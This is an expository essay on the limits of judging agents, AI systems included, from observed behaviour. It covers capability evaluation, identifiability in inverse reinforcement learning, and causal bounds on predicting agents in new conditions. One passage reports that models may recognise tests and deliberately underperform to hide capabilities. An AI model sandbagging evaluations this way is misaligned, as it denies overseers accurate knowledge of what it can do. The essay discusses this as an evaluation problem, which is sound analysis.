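# How reliably a capable AI system can judge other agents by observation alone

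## Judging an agent by watching it: terms and standards

Behavioural inference means drawing conclusions about an agent from a record of what it did. The agent may be a person, a program or an AI system, and the conclusions may be about its next action, its aims or the limits of its ability. AI systems have to make such inferences too, as when a driverless car anticipates what a cyclist will do or a poker program works out how its opponents bet. They usually cannot question the other agent or look inside it.

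Suppose a dispatcher program assigns coding jobs to other programs. Its log shows that one of them has finished twenty easy jobs without a mistake, and the dispatcher must now judge whether that program could do a hard one. The dispatcher is the *observer*, the system that forms the judgement, and the program is the *target*, the agent under judgement. The observer works from *observation alone*, which means it sees the target's behaviour and the results but cannot set tests, change the conditions or inspect the target's inner workings.

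The target's *policy* is the rule that gives its action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. The log samples this policy only on easy jobs. How the target would handle a hard job may depend on its *world model*, its internal representation of how its surroundings work and respond to actions, and the log gives only indirect evidence about that model. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which the observer watched the target and those in which it must predict the target's behavior. Here the shift is from easy jobs to a hard one, so the hard job is *out of distribution*.

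Suppose, using invented numbers, that strong programs get 99% of easy jobs and 60% of hard ones right, while weak programs get 95% and 5% right. Twenty easy successes in a row are then about 2.3 times as likely from a strong program as from a weak one. A dispatcher that started at even odds should now think it about 70% likely that the program is strong, and should raise its forecast of success on the hard job from 33% to 43%. A single success on a hard job, instead of the twenty easy ones, would have raised the forecast to 56%. If strong and weak programs were equally likely to get an easy job right, no number of easy successes would change the odds.

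People seem to reason in roughly this way about each other. In *Inferring Arithmetic Skill from Speed and Accuracy*, Mercier, de Lanerolle and colleagues (2026) showed 224 participants whether a virtual agent had got one arithmetic question right within 30 seconds, and asked them to predict its results on fourteen others. The average predictions followed the true frequencies closely, accounting for 74% of the variation. A Bayesian model built on item response theory, the statistics behind standardised tests, fitted the predictions better than two rules of thumb. In a second study, participants seemed to ignore one piece of evidence, whether the agent had worked under a short or a long time limit. They also had an advantage the dispatcher may lack, because they were judging human performance and had a good sense of which sums people find hard.

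### Conduct, aims and capability

An observer may want to know what the target will do next, what it wants or believes, or what it is capable of. To predict the next action, the observer needs to know only the target's policy. If the next job is another easy one, the dispatcher can extrapolate from the log without any theory of the target, and it soon learns whether its prediction was right.

An agent's wants and beliefs have to be inferred from the record of its behaviour, and some are harder to infer than others. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2025) had a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, play characters in a simulated grid world. Each character had one of four motives (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine moral outlooks borrowed from the game Dungeons & Dragons. Neural networks given the record of play identified the motive correctly 98–100% of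 the time, but the best of them identified the outlook only 34% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. A character that wants wealth keeps going after resources, but one that helps a stranger may be kind, may expect a favour back or may be building a coalition, and the act looks the same in each case.

The 34% figure should be interpreted with care because the characters did not always act out their assigned outlook in an obvious way. When a warden offered one "chaotic evil" character power over helpless prisoners, the character reported the abuse to higher authorities. Starace and Soule think the underlying model's safety training probably explains such behavior. Part of the shortfall may therefore be due to assigned outlooks that affected play too little for a network to infer them.

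*Capability* is what the target could do if it tried under suitable conditions, whether or not anyone has seen it do so. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a similar philosophical account, on which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". *Performance* is what the target actually did. A target can perform well without the capability, or have the capability and perform badly. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates this with one student who cheats and passes without knowing the subject, and another who knows it but fails from anxiety. Capability is the hardest of the three to infer because it depends on what would happen if the target tried. A wrong forecast of the next action is exposed when the target acts, but a wrong verdict of "it could not do that" may never be exposed, since the target may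 never try.

Observation can more easily show that an agent has a capability than that it lacks one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, hold that a completed task "conclusively establishes" the capability and so sets a lower bound on what a system can do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that success on a single test does not establish a capacity. These positions are closer than they seem, because a success shows that the target can do at least what it did once the observer has ruled out a lucky guess or a copied answer. Showing that the target can succeed reliably takes more than one instance.

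Nothing comparable holds for failure. The conditions may have been wrong, for a start. Barnett and Thiergart cite a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, at first exploited only 5% of one class of memory errors. Other researchers then gave the same model a better set of supporting tools, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. Someone who had watched only the early runs would have had an accurate record and a badly wrong idea of what the model could do. (One can object that the later figure belongs to the model and its tools together. That is fair, and it means that a claim about capability should say which conditions count as suitable.)

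Often an observer sees only that the target never did something, and has no failure to interpret. The target may have had no motive to do it. If the dispatcher pays the same for every job, a strong program has every reason to stick to easy ones, and its log will look just like a weak program's. The target may also have had no opportunity. Manheim points out in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that driverless cars keep to the speed limit, so nobody knows whether they would still be safer than human drivers at much higher speeds. He makes a related point about tests on which both people and machines get everything right, since a perfect score cannot distinguish a slightly better system from a far better one.

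Concealment is a worse problem, because the target hides the skills the observer most wants to know about. Barnett and Thiergart describe how a system might recognise a test for hacking ability and deliberately do badly on it. Part of this ability already exists. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for an international scientific review, reports that some models can tell an evaluation from ordinary use and alter their behaviour accordingly. A longer log helps little if the target has a steady reason to hold back, because the extra entries will show the same underperformance.

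### Watching, intervening and looking inside

Watching an agent's everyday behaviour can mislead an observer about what the agent knows. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of infants, who drop their favourite toys with no sign of concern about what gravity will do to them. Anyone who judged by this behaviour would conclude that infants do not know that unsupported objects fall. But when psychologists staged puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in mid-air, the infants stared longer at the floating ones, as if something had gone wrong. They knew that unsupported objects fall, but may have been too clumsy with their hands to show it in their everyday behaviour.

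The puppet show is an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the target's situation, made from outside. It removed the need for motor control and produced an event that never happens in a nursery. Inspection of internals would go further and look for the expectation in the infant's brain activity, without requiring the infant to do anything. In a rough parallel, a language model may fail a test because it cannot answer in the required format, yet, as *Agentic Large Language Models* notes, the probabilities it assigns to the alternative answers may show the relevant competence.

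Interventions can also strengthen the case that an agent lacks an ability. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers do not learn to speak, but that might be only because of their vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Firestone takes this as better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than their failure to speak, because the experiment removed the vocal tract as an explanation. An observer who can only watch has to wait for circumstances that rule out such explanations, and these may never arise. The dispatcher could learn a good deal by assigning the hard job with a large reward attached, but that would be a test, which observation alone excludes.

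### Three standards of reliability

Whether a judgement is reliable depends on the standard applied, and the least demanding standard is accuracy in conditions like those observed. If a system answers 60% of the questions in a test set correctly, an observer can expect about 60% on further questions from the same set. If the observer states probabilities, they should also be *calibrated*, meaning that events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time.

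An observer's predictions can be accurate on average but poor on individual tasks. In *Human Learning about AI Performance*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) asked people how likely ChatGPT was to solve various school mathematics questions. The average answer was 80%, close to the true rate of 82%. But across individual questions, people's beliefs explained only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's performance, compared with 39% when they judged other people. Participants had assumed that ChatGPT would struggle where humans struggle, but its success on these questions was unrelated to how difficult humans found them. They expected too much of it on the easy questions and too little on the hard ones, so a different mix of questions would have made their average prediction inaccurate too.

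Validity in new conditions is a stricter standard, which a judgement can fail even if it is always right in familiar conditions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here A and B, to get the best average outcome. It knows the exact success rates in its usual patients, which are two in five for A and three in five for B. An observer correctly predicts that it will prefer B. The AI then moves to patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a fixed level.

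The paper gives two world models that the AI might have, which agree on everything anyone could observe in the usual patients. In one, B would work for four in five of the new patients and A for one in five. In the other, A would work for four in five and B for two in five. The AI will prescribe whichever treatment works for more of the new patients according to its own model, and the observer cannot tell which model that is. More records from the usual patients would not help, because both models predict the same records. Bellot and colleagues derive bounds on what such an agent might do in new conditions, but in this example the bounds rule out neither treatment.

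The remaining standard is whether the judgement leads to good decisions. A mediocre forecast can be good enough for this. With a 43% chance of success, the dispatcher should hand over the hard job if a failure loses less than about three-quarters of what a success gains, and a more precise forecast would matter only when the loss is close to that threshold. A forecast that is fairly accurate overall can also do harm, because people use it to choose where to rely on the target, and its errors are then concentrated in the cases they choose. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of people generalising from what a language model had got right or wrong to where else it might succeed. When mistakes were serious, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the tasks people picked for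 them, because their strengths were not where people expected.

Dreyfuss and Raux reach a similar result in an economic model. A firm that thinks of AI ability as it thinks of human ability never settles on using AI for only the easy tasks or only the hard ones, even when that would be most profitable. If the AI seems good enough at one kind of task, the firm concludes that it is capable in general and gives it the other kind too.

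Evidence on these standards can come from proofs, experiments and field records. A proof covers every target that fits its assumptions, including targets nobody has built yet, but checking whether a real system fits them is a separate and often harder task. In an experiment, researchers can set the truth in advance, as Starace and Soule did when they assigned motives and outlooks, and then count the observer's mistakes. The results may not hold in a different set-up, and Starace and Soule's networks did worse on characters played by other language models. Field records come from real conditions, where mistakes have consequences, but they cover only the situations that happened to arise and rarely establish what the target intended or could have done.

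## Proofs that one pattern of behaviour fits many agents

Machine learning researchers call the inference of goals from behaviour *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a *reward*, a number that scores what happens, and a program learns a policy that collects as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, the observer knows the policy and tries to infer the reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, stated the problem mathematically and suggested that solving it could help teach machines a skill from demonstrations and work out what a natural system is optimising.

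Knowing an agent's reward helps most when conditions change and its past behaviour stops being a reliable guide. Economists have long worked on inferring rewards from behaviour, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys their work alongside the machine learning research. One of its examples is Denmark, which has taxed new cars heavily for so long that its records contain little about how people would behave under a low tax. Economists used drivers' choices under the high tax to infer their preferences, and then computed what they would do under other rates. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. These examples suggest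 that observers can infer goals well enough to be useful, but only if they first assume something about the target.

### Many rewards for one policy

Ng and Russell considered a target that moves between a finite number of states. In each state it picks an action, and the action fixes the probabilities of the next state. A reward that arrives one step later counts for γ times as much, where γ lies between 0 and 1. Let R list the reward of each state, let P_π be the table of transition probabilities when the target follows its policy π, and let P_a be the table when it takes action a everywhere. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

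(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the target can expect from each state if it keeps to its policy. The inequality means that the target would never gain by taking action a for one step and then returning to its policy. An observer who knows the policy and the environment can write out all these inequalities and keep every R that satisfies them. R = 0 always satisfies them, because all policies are equally good when every reward is zero. Ng and Russell called this surplus of solutions degeneracy and dealt with it by rules of thumb, such as choosing the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

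Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying all of them by a positive number, changes nothing about what the target would do in any environment. The ambiguity that matters arises because the target never faced a choice that would reveal what it values. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y somewhat less and pass through y whenever a shortest route to x allows. If the experimenter moves the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four, and the agent goes to y, the experimenter can conclude that it values y too.

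Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter with complete control of the environment can recover an agent's reward to any precision, apart from the choice of units. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs. For each remaining state, the experimenter offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent switches. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Without such control, the results can be poor. In simulated mazes where one square was worth 10 and five others were worth 1, the best method that used a single maze was off by more than 5 on the square where its error was largest. The proof assumes that the experimenter can intervene and that the agent never makes a mistake, conditions that observers often lack.

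Real targets make mistakes, so most methods now assume that the target picks better options more often than worse ones. This noise helps the observer, because the frequencies show how much better one option is, not only which is best. But the reward is still not *identifiable*, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it uniquely. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the remaining ambiguity. If each state s is assigned any number Φ(s), adding Φ(s) − γΦ(s′) to the reward for moving from s to s′ leaves the target's behaviour unchanged. When the discounted rewards along a path are summed, the additions cancel except for the Φ of the starting state, which no action can change.

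*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same freedom in terms of long-run value. For any values the observer assigns to the states, exactly one reward function reproduces the observed policy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the limit beyond finite sets of states and actions.

Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, under the usual models of behaviour, it does no harm to choose any of the rewards that fit the same policy, as long as the observer uses the inferred reward in the environment it came from. If the environment changes even slightly, there is no guarantee, and two such rewards may be as far apart as the paper's measure of distance allows.

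That sounds implausible, but an invented case shows how it happens. A courier uses a road that is clear half the time, and the alternative is a detour worth 0. Perhaps the courier values the road at 1 whatever the traffic. Or perhaps it values a clear run at 1,000 and a jam at −998, which also averages 1, so that its behaviour is the same. Now suppose the road is clear only 49% of the time. A courier with the flat values carries on as before. For a courier with the extreme values the average has fallen to about −19, and it takes the detour. (Bellot and colleagues, with their two medical treatments, study the corresponding ambiguity in an agent's world model.)

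### The planner and the reward

All these results assume that the observer knows how the target turns wants into actions, whether perfectly or with a known kind of noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They divide the target into a reward R and a *planner* p, a rule that takes any reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all the target's skill, biases and mistakes. If the target's policy is π, a pair (p, R) is compatible with the evidence whenever p(R) = π.

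They also assumed that the observer knows the environment and has perfect knowledge of the target's policy, including what the target would do in states it has not yet reached. The observer can already predict every action, so more data on the target's behaviour could not help it work out anything it still doesn't know.

Their Theorem 1 has two parts. For any policy π and any reward R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. And for any planner p that can produce π, there is a reward R such that p(R) = π. The first part holds because p can be the planner that returns π for every reward. The second part is true by definition, since a planner that can produce π must do so for some reward.

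The theorem implies that, without an assumption about the planner, behaviour does not restrict the reward at all. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that, whatever an assistant does when trying to serve the target, some reward that fits the evidence makes the assistant's loss at least half the largest possible loss.

Judgements of capability face the same problem, because skill is part of the planner. An observer will treat every failure as a choice if it assumes that the target is rational, or as a lack of ability if it assumes that the target always tries its best.

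### Why simplicity does not settle it

One reply is that some explanations are implausible. Nobody who sees a woman drink a glass of water supposes that she wants to stay thirsty and is bad at getting what she wants. When theories fit the same data, scientists prefer the simpler one, and perhaps an observer could choose between combinations of planner and reward in the same way.

Armstrong and Mindermann spend most of their paper on this reply. They measure the simplicity of a thing by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Three degenerate decompositions then turn out to be among the simplest available:

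- The target wants nothing. Its reward is zero everywhere, and its planner returns π regardless.
- The target wants to do exactly what it does. Its reward is 1 for the action that π takes in each state and 0 for any other, and its planner greedily picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The target wants to avoid exactly what it does. Its reward is −1 for the action that π takes and 0 for any other, and its planner always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

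For any pair that fits the evidence, including the true one, a program that writes out the pair can produce the policy with one more short instruction that feeds the reward to the planner. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a program that has the policy can also build each degenerate pair with a short instruction, such as "give 1 for whatever π does". Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a small constant more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

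A related argument uses the negative of the reward. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward as p would treat its negative. The pair (−p, −R) then produces the same policy as (p, R), because the two minus signs cancel, and it takes hardly any more code to write down. The true account of a target is therefore about as simple as one that gives the target the opposite wants.

These arguments depend on what counts as a short instruction, which varies with the programming language. Someone could rig a language so that the true pair of planner and reward has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out by considering only languages in which operations like negation and picking a maximum are short, which seems fair. They also find that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help, and neither does limiting the complexity of the planner alone or the reward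 alone.

They also suggest that the true decomposition of a human being is much more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. Their evidence is that an accurate planner would have to contain a lot of detail about human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also differ between cultures, and even within one person over time. The claim about complexity is a conjecture, and it may well fail for simpler agents. A chess program made of a short search routine and a short scoring rule probably has no description much shorter than the true one. The reversal argument does not need the conjecture, and it is more worrying for anyone building an assistant, because an assistant that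 got the sign of a person's wants wrong would work directly against that person.

### A hand of poker

A planner that always does the worst thing is implausible, but Armstrong and Mindermann also give an example in which nobody behaves perversely. Alice, playing Texas hold'em against Bob, has a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, one of the 990 pairs of cards he might have, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls rather than folding.

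Perhaps she wants the money and has gone by the odds. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has judged from his confidence that he holds the tens. The two motives are exact opposites in this hand, yet each leads to the same call when combined with a sensible reading of the situation.

The paper writes out both versions of Alice as short programs. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who could read the code could probably tell which Alice was playing, provided the variable names meant what they appeared to mean. In practice, people would watch her play other hands, especially ones in which she knew Bob's cards. That often works, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that people who do this rely on a great many assumptions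 about how other people think.

### What an intervention adds

A small calculation shows which ambiguities an intervention can remove. Suppose a target picks option 1 over option 2 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βg)). Here g is the *value gap*, or how much more the target values option 1 than option 2, and β is the target's *consistency*. When β is zero the target chooses at random, and when β is large it nearly always picks the option it values more.

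The probability depends only on the product βg. A target with β = 1 and g = 2 cares more about the difference but chooses more erratically than one with β = 4 and g = 0.5. Both pick option 1 with probability 0.88, so a million observed choices would not distinguish them. The more general models that Rawat and Rust survey have the same feature, because their choice probabilities depend on value divided by the scale of the noise.

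Now someone adds an outside bonus of 1 to option 1. The erratic target then picks option 1 with probability 0.953 and the careful one with probability 0.998. The erratic target therefore takes option 2 about once in 21 choices and the careful one about once in 400, so a hundred choices would usually be enough to tell them apart. The observer can also calculate β, because the bonus raises the logarithm of the odds on option 1 from βg to β(g + 1), an increase of β.

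| Consistency β | Value gap g | Worth of the bonus to the target | Picks option 1 before | Picks option 1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.953 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| −1 | −2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.731 |
| −1 | −2 | −1 | 0.88 | 0.953 |

The lower half of the table describes targets with a negative β, which prefer option 2 and tend to choose against their own preference. If such a target likes the bonus, the intervention reveals the negative β, because the target then picks option 1 less often. But if it dislikes the bonus as much as an ordinary target would like it, its choices match those of the erratic target in the top row both before and after the intervention. The experiment therefore can't rule out this case, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair.

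An observer can therefore use the bonus to separate consistency from value only if they already know what the bonus is worth to the target. The bonus also supplies the unit of measurement. Without something of known worth for comparison, β = 1 with g = 2 and β = 4 with g = 0.5 could describe the same agent in different units. Theorem 1 therefore implies that experiments can still be useful, but only with at least one assumption about the target.

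### Assumptions about the target

People judge each other's wants and weaknesses all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. They call these beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour *normative assumptions*. Even a fairly weak one can rule out a lot. For example, an observer who assumes that the target likes money can pay the bonus in cash and rule out the bottom row of the table. A designer can write such assumptions into an observer, or the observer can pick them up in training, as a language model may pick up ideas of how rational people are.

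Another approach is to learn the target's biases from data. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the model of behaviour and the reward in separate steps, but met significant practical difficulties, according to Skalse and Abate. Armstrong and Mindermann, who discuss an early version of the work, say that the method learned the model of behaviour from labelled examples and assumed that the target was close to noisily rational. An observer that knows what a target wants in some tasks can learn how the target goes wrong in them, but its knowledge of those wants comes from a source other than the target's behaviour.

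Watching the target in many environments removes the ambiguity in Amin and Singh's maze but not the one Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because a planner that ignores the reward can determine behaviour in many environments as easily as in one. Once the observer has fixed some facts about the planner, though, seeing the target in more environments helps. When a shop changes its prices, for example, the change is much the same experiment as the bonus, and someone who can only watch may learn from it.

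Recent methods make different kinds of assumptions. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the reward is sparse or has a simple mathematical structure. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) make assumptions about the demonstrators' competence instead. They learn from several imperfect demonstrators at once, keeping only the rewards under which each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best possible by no more than a stated amount.

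Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of possible rewards. If the demonstrators are varied enough, every remaining reward makes the ideal policy nearly optimal, even when no demonstrator came close to that policy. This is an advance on methods that need one perfect demonstrator. But somebody has to state in advance how bad each demonstrator may be, and a bound that is too strict can rule out the true reward. A reward that is the same everywhere is never ruled out, so Kim and colleagues need a further rule to avoid picking it.

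Every method assumes something, and Skalse and Abate worked out how wrong the standard models' assumptions can be before the answer is useless. An observer who assumes the wrong β still ranks all the target's possible policies correctly, because the error only stretches or shrinks the reward. In the calculation above, an observer who took β to be 1 when it was really 4 would report a gap of 2 instead of 0.5, but would be right about which option the target prefers. With the noisy-choice model, this is the only mistake an observer can make and still get the whole ranking right. An observer who wants to know only which policies are best for the target can be wrong about more, as long as the target takes its best actions most often and all other actions occasionally. If the observer assumes that the target is perfectly optimal, that assumption must be exactly right.

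Under the standard models, a slight mistake about how steeply the target discounts the future, or about how its environment works, can also make the inferred reward badly wrong. Mistakes about discounting are likely in practice, because most methods assume that people discount at a constant rate, and a large body of research suggests that they do not.

### Whether more intelligence would help

These difficulties may apply only to observers of ordinary intelligence. In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that people greatly underestimate how much a superior mind could learn from a little data. He claims that a superintelligence watching webcam footage of a falling apple would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though it might still favour Newtonian mechanics. His standard of comparison is Solomonoff induction, an idealised procedure that considers every computable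 hypothesis, gives more weight to simpler ones, and revises the weights as data arrive. No physical computer could run it. Each new bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, and Yudkowsky thinks human science comes nowhere near that limit.

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that some predictions are impossible at any level of intelligence. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather simulations work well for a few days, but after about ten days they are less accurate than historical climate averages. If an error doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, and Heninger and Johnson think this probably makes some important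 aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. They add that nobody yet knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with discovering the laws behind some data, while Heninger and Johnson are mainly concerned with forecasting particular events. An observer might know that a person chooses option 1 in 88% of cases without being able to predict their next choice. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often, though not always, predictable.

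Neither argument bears directly on Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because their observer can already predict everything the agent does and still cannot recover the cause. Intelligence alone would not help. If two pairs of planner and reward yield the same policy, each observation is equally probable under both, so no amount of such evidence changes the odds between them. Solomonoff induction would keep the odds set by its preference for simplicity, which are close to even for a pair and its reversal. Yudkowsky grants the general principle, writing that a bit of data carries no information about a quantity it is uncorrelated with.

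His own story contains an example. Astronomers receive about four million bits from flickering stars, and a civilisation full of Einsteins studies them for years. Two theories survive, one that the message is a projection from a five-dimensional space and the other that it is a kind of computation on a grid. The Einsteins can't decide between them until ten years later, when the stars start flickering again and the first 128 bits of the new message provide the different kind of data they needed.

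A better argument for the intelligent observer is that a real target has a history and a body or a program. An observer that understood evolution, or how engineers train software, could work out which planners are likely to exist. The people in Yudkowsky's story do something like this when they reconstruct how the aliens evolved and then guess at their psychology. Such reasoning could make the absurd decompositions very improbable, and a more intelligent observer would presumably be better at it. But it would still have to decide which parts of the mechanism count as wants and which as mistakes, and it would be using evidence from outside the record of behaviour. Most people would bet that Alice called because she wanted the money, but they would be relying on what they know about poker players, since the call itself fits both explanations equally well.

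## Proofs about predicting an agent in conditions never observed

An observer who knows exactly what a target wants may still fail to predict what it will do in new conditions, because the target's choice also depends on its world model, and several world models may fit its observed behavior. Bellot and colleagues' example is the medical AI whose new patients also take a second drug. They built on a general theorem about cause and effect to prove how much an observer can predict in such cases.

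### Seeing and doing

A *structural causal model* describes a system as a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables and hidden influences. The hidden influences have fixed probabilities, and the rules never form a loop. An intervention replaces the rule for one variable with a constant and leaves the other rules unchanged.

Suppose a cyclist and the cars beside her always stop at a crossing when the light is red and never when it is green. In one model she follows the light, and in another she follows the cars. Both models predict the same behavior in ordinary traffic. But if a police officer holds the cars back on green, the first model predicts that she will ride on and the second that she will stop. An observer could not learn which she will do by watching more years of ordinary traffic.

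The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about cause and effect into three levels, which he called seeing, doing and imagining. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives what we can learn about a disease from a symptom as an example of seeing, and whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache as an example of doing. Imagining concerns what would have happened to the same people if they had acted differently.

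Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) named these levels the Pearl Causal Hierarchy in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. According to *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), their *causal hierarchy theorem* shows that, for almost all structural causal models, data from a lower level are not enough to answer the questions at a higher one. Even unlimited records of an undisturbed system therefore do not, in general, determine what would happen under an intervention.

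The theorem does not rule out learning about causes without experiments. Someone who already knows which variables influence which can often calculate an effect from ordinary records, and anyone who knew that the cyclist never looks at the cars could predict her behaviour on green. But that knowledge has to come from outside the records. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) applies the same point to AI training. It argues that, at least in the worst cases, a system trained only to predict observations need not learn what interventions would do.

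### What the observer assumes about the target

Bellot and colleagues represent the target's world model as a structural causal model. They claim only that the target behaves as if it had such a model, whether or not it contains one. The target picks the decision with the highest expected *utility* according to this model, where utility is a score between 0 and 1. In the medical example, the utility is 1 if the treatment works and 0 if it fails.

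To connect this model to the record, Bellot and colleagues assume *grounding*. A target is grounded in an environment if its model gives the correct probabilities for everything that follows from each of its possible decisions there. For example, the medical AI's model correctly gives how often each treatment works in its usual patients and how often success occurs together with each level of blood pressure. The model may still be wrong about things that never happen in that environment, such as the effect of the second drug. They think grounding may be a reasonable assumption for a system trained by reinforcement learning in that environment.

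When conditions change, the observer wants to know the target's *preference gap* between two decisions, which is the expected utility of the first minus that of the second, according to the target's own model of the new conditions. The observer does not have that model, but it can look for the smallest gap among all the models that fit the record. If that gap is above zero, the target is certain to reject the second decision.

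A target is *weakly predictable* in a given situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision in this way, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. When there are only two possible decisions, the definitions are equivalent. When there are more, weak predictability may be enough for safety, provided the observer can rule out the dangerous decisions.

### Five kinds of patient

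The medical example has five equally common kinds of patient, which neither the AI nor the observer can see. Blood pressure is either "controlled", meaning at the level the second drug produces, or not. The table shows how each kind responds to treatments A and B. The last two columns give the responses under two possible world models, one that leads the AI to choose B for patients on the second drug and one that leads it to choose A.

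| Kind of patient | Controlled without the drug | Usual result of A / B | On the drug, model favouring B: A / B | On the drug, model favouring A: A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | fails / works | fails / works | fails / works |
| 2 | no | fails / works | fails / fails | works / fails |
| 3 | no | works / fails | fails / works | works / fails |
| 4 | yes | works / works | works / works | works / works |
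| 5 | no | fails / fails | fails / works | works / fails |
| Success rate | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

The models agree about patients of kinds 1 and 4. Their blood pressure is controlled even without the drug, so the drug changes nothing for them and the usual records already cover their responses. The drug changes the blood pressure of kinds 2, 3 and 5. The records contain no case of such a patient with controlled blood pressure, so a grounded AI can believe anything about how these patients would respond in that condition.

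This limits the preference gap. For patients on the drug, B works for kinds 1 and 4, which are two-fifths of the total, so the AI's estimate of B's success rate must lie between 0.4 and 1, whatever it believes about the rest. Treatment A works for kind 4 and fails for kind 1, so the estimate for A must lie between 0.2 and 0.8. The gap in favour of B is smallest when the estimate is 0.4 for B and 0.8 for A, which gives 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. The gap in favour of A is smallest when the estimate is 0.2 for A and 1 for B, which gives 0.2 − 1 = −0.8.

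Both numbers are negative, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment. The AI may believe that B is worse than A by as much as 0.4, or better by as much as 0.8. The record helps a little, because without it either difference could be as large as 1. The model favouring A lies exactly at the −0.4 limit, so no other analysis of the same record could improve on that figure. The calculation does not assign probabilities to the models, so the lopsided range does not mean that the AI will probably choose B.

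### When an observer can rule out a decision

Theorem 1 generalises this calculation. Suppose an intervention sets some variable, or several, to the value z, and the target sees the context c before it decides. The observer can rule out decision e exactly when there is another decision d for which

u_d P_d(c,z) / (P_d(c,z) + 1 − P_d(z)) − (u_e P_e(c,z) + 1 − P_e(z)) / (P_e(c,z) + 1 − P_e(z)) > 0.

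Here P_d(z) is the share of recorded cases with decision d in which the value z arose without intervention, and P_d(c,z) is the share with both z and the context c. The average utility in the cases with both is u_d. The intervention would have changed the remaining cases, a share of 1 − P_d(z), so the record does not show how they would have turned out under it.

The first fraction is the worst the target could expect from d, which happens if all the changed cases end up in context c, adding to the denominator, and all fail, adding nothing to the numerator. The second fraction is the best the target could expect from e, which happens if the changed cases all succeed. If the first fraction is larger than the second, the target will not choose e. Otherwise, there are two world models that fit the record and lead to opposite preferences, and Bellot and colleagues show how to build them.

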